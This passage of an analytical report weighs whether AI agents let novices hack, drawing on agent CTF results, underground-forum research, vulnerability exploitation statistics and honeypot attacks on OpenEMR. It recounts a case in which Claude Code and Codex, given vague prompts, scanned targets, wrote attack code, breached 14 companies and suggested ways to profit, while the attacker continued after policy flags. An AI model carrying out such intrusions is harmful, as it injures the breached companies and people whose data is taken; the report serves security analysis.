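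This study tested agents, although its title is about novices. The researchers running it knew that each system was vulnerable and that the challenges had solutions. A novice would also have had to install Claude Code, which Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge may daunt some people. They still conclude that people without security expertise can now solve all the challenges if they can install the program. That seems likely, given how simple the prompts were, but confirming it would require a trial with novices.

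Results from the university contest support RAND's conclusion. Tang and colleagues ran four agent programs, each with three Claude models, on the same challenges the human players faced. The best combination of program and model scored 4,900 of 7,700 possible points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32. The agents wrote their own prompts as they went, so they avoided the mistakes that held back many human players.

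RAND switched to an agent and to newer models at the same time, so the retest does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. The reported times and costs may also be slightly too low, because in one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same system. Nobody was trying to detect or stop the attacks, so Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests.

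RAND's results are only indirect evidence about SQL injection, path traversal and SSRF, because neither study's summary mentions them. According to the first study's summary, the challenges involved network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An agent that can carry out a long attack on an operating system can probably exploit a simple SQL injection flaw too, but RAND's figures don't measure that.

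### Agents against web flaws

The AI security company Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz built ten web challenges based on real incidents. In one, SSRF gave access to a cloud metadata service, the same kind of target that Mindgard reached through The Librarian. According to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, the companies gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro standard testing tools in mid to late 2025, and all three models solved the same nine challenges when told which website to attack.

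The SSRF challenge was one of three that usually took more than one run, with success rates between 30% and 60%. If the runs are independent, an attacker has an 83% chance of at least one success in five runs at the 30% rate, and a 99% chance at the 60% rate. A run cost about $2, so the researchers considered such challenges solved.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the models in RAND's trial, where people using chatbots mostly failed. The challenges were different, so the results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that the human operators partly explain the trial's poor results, and that the models could already do more when they had tools and worked by themselves.

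Of the five parts of skill, the agents handled finding the flaw, writing the request and interpreting the result. The researchers supplied the target, which they knew was vulnerable. When the agents were instead given all the websites at once, they jumped between sites, solved fewer challenges and typically spent 2 to 2.5 times as much on each success. In a separate test based on a real investigation, an agent worked for an hour and made about 500 tool calls without finding the vulnerability, which a human analyst found in about five minutes. Choosing where to look was therefore still a useful human skill in 2025.

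Agents have improved considerably since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI has built. The success rates from 2025, and probably those from RAND's retest, now underestimate what the best agents can do.

### Why criminals showed little interest

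Many low-skilled criminals apparently found little use for AI while the newer agents were still in development. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, the Cambridge forum study posted in March 2026, draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground. The researchers found much interest in AI but little evidence that it had made cybercrime easier to get into.

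The researchers considered two ways in which AI might change cybercrime. In the more extreme one, a single person automates the work of a whole gang. In the milder one, which they call "vibercrime", chatbots help newcomers write code but leave the business of cybercrime much as it was. They concluded that even the milder description might exaggerate what had happened so far. People who were already skilled used AI to check for errors and look up code, much as they had used reference sheets before. AI had more effect on fraud that was already heavily automated, such as search-result manipulation, social media bots and some romance scams.

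Beginners had less use for code-writing tools because they already had ready-made scripts, much like the SQL injection string of 2008. AI adds little when a working script is already free. RAND's researchers emphasise the opposite case, in which no skilled programmer has shared a script. That would once have stopped an unskilled attacker, but Claude Code can now write and run a script on request. AI should therefore help beginners most with flaws that are new, obscure or found only in one company's own software.

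The researchers also think people exaggerate the role of unrestricted chatbots in teaching hacking. Newcomers join forums partly for company and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot doesn't provide in the same way. But someone who gets everything they need from an agent has less reason to ask questions on a forum, so a study of forum posts might miss the new attackers it is meant to find.

The posts end in December 2025, months before RAND's retest. Coding agents already existed and the researchers looked for signs of their use, so the study is good evidence that low-skilled criminals had not widely adopted the earlier versions. It doesn't cover what they did after agents could complete a whole attack from vague instructions. Because the study describes what criminals were doing in 2025, it doesn't conflict with RAND's finding about what agents could do in April 2026.

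### One attacker and 14 companies

A case from June 2026 comes closest to what RAND predicted. OALABS, a security research group, recovered records of more than 1,000 sessions in which one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the records document breaches of at least 14 companies.

The attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude then looked for exposed services and possible flaws, wrote the attack code, checked that it had gained access and collected data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical skill the attacker seemed to lack. This is stronger evidence than most reports of AI-assisted crime because the records include the attacker's prompts as well as the results. Claude registered only nine policy violations and Codex one, and the attacker continued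 after most of them.

The attacker was careless as well as inexperienced, and at one point asked Claude to edit a CV containing their full name. But this "low-skilled" attacker had probably broken into systems before, since they were running the agents on somebody else's server and had a collection of stolen Claude installations. Help Net Security does not report which types of flaw the agent exploited, so the case can't be counted as SQL injection, path traversal or SSRF.

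Nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made any money. The agents eventually suggested ways to profit from the stolen data, though most of their policy violations occurred at this stage. This fits an argument in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that criminals' main difficulties include dull administrative work and turning stolen goods into cash. An agent that breaks into a company solves only part of a criminal's problem. The 14 companies had to deal with the breaches whether or not the attacker profited.

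Anthropic found that, among actors who misused its models, the share it rated as medium or high risk rose in under a year, from 33% in the first half of the period studied to 56% in the second. It also found that people no longer had to be among the most technically sophisticated to work through every stage of an attack.

The risk ratings depend on what people use the model for, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines inside a network. Skilled attackers do these things too, so the increase in ratings does not by itself show that beginners are becoming more capable. The finding about whole attacks is more relevant, but Anthropic can analyse only the misuse it detects. Skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection, in which case the people it finds would be less skilled on average than attackers in general.

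### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a report by a company that tracks attacks on publicly recorded flaws, shows little sign that attackers are exploiting a growing share of those flaws. One might expect that share to grow if agents had already produced a large wave of new attackers.

| Measure | Earlier figure | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
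| Newly exploited flaws, relative to flaws published in the same period | 2.7% (second half of 2023) | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

The percentage in the first row fell even though more flaws were newly exploited than in the previous six months. Their number rose by 10%, to 495, while the number of flaws published rose by 45%. Much of the growth in published flaws came from people using AI to find them, including many who wanted to fix them. The extra flaws may be less attractive to attackers, or too recent for attacks to have come to light. VulnCheck warns that exploitation often follows months or years after publication, so the number exploited could still catch up.

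So far, flaws found with AI don't seem unusually dangerous. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who did the analysis, thinks AI is currently helping defenders more than attackers.

Later figures show more activity. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than twice the total for 2025, while the exploited share stayed at about 1.4%. If that share applies to the whole total, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws, compared with 495 in the first half of the year. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google figure of an almost 100% increase in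 the number of exploitations.

CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000 in 2025, or about 1%. That count includes only flaws published in 2025, while the 1.4% for early 2026 also includes older flaws that attackers had just started to exploit, so the two percentages do not show an increase.

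Estimates of speed have the same problem. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a figure from the security company Rapid7 that seems hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's median of 80 days. VulnCheck's median is much longer because about 30% of the flaws it counted had been public for more than a year.

None of these figures directly measures how many beginners are attacking. A flaw counts once whether one expert exploits it or a thousand beginners do. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) explain in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that attacks are concentrated on a small, high-impact group of flaws. If beginners used agents mainly against those same flaws, the number of attackers could rise sharply without changing the share of flaws exploited. The steady share is better evidence against the prediction that AI would soon lead attackers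 to exploit most of the flaws that had previously been too much trouble.

### Attacks on a medical-records system

SQL injection was still a practical way to attack ordinary software in November 2026. That month, researchers published more than 100 flaws, including SQL injection and path traversal, in OpenEMR, a free medical-records program that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived on November 9, one day after the first batch of flaws became public.

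By November 27, the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks. SQL injection accounted for 594 (56%), and flaws that let attackers read or write files accounted for 416 (about 40%). These totals don't show how many people were involved. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and the decoys recorded 637 events in a spike on November 17, so a few automated programs probably produced most of the count.

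Baines attributes the attacks to a small number of actors with "purpose-built (or AI-built) tools". An unskilled attacker with an agent could have moved that fast, but so could an experienced one who wrote a script on the day the flaws became public. The decoys could record the requests, but not whether a person or a model had written them.
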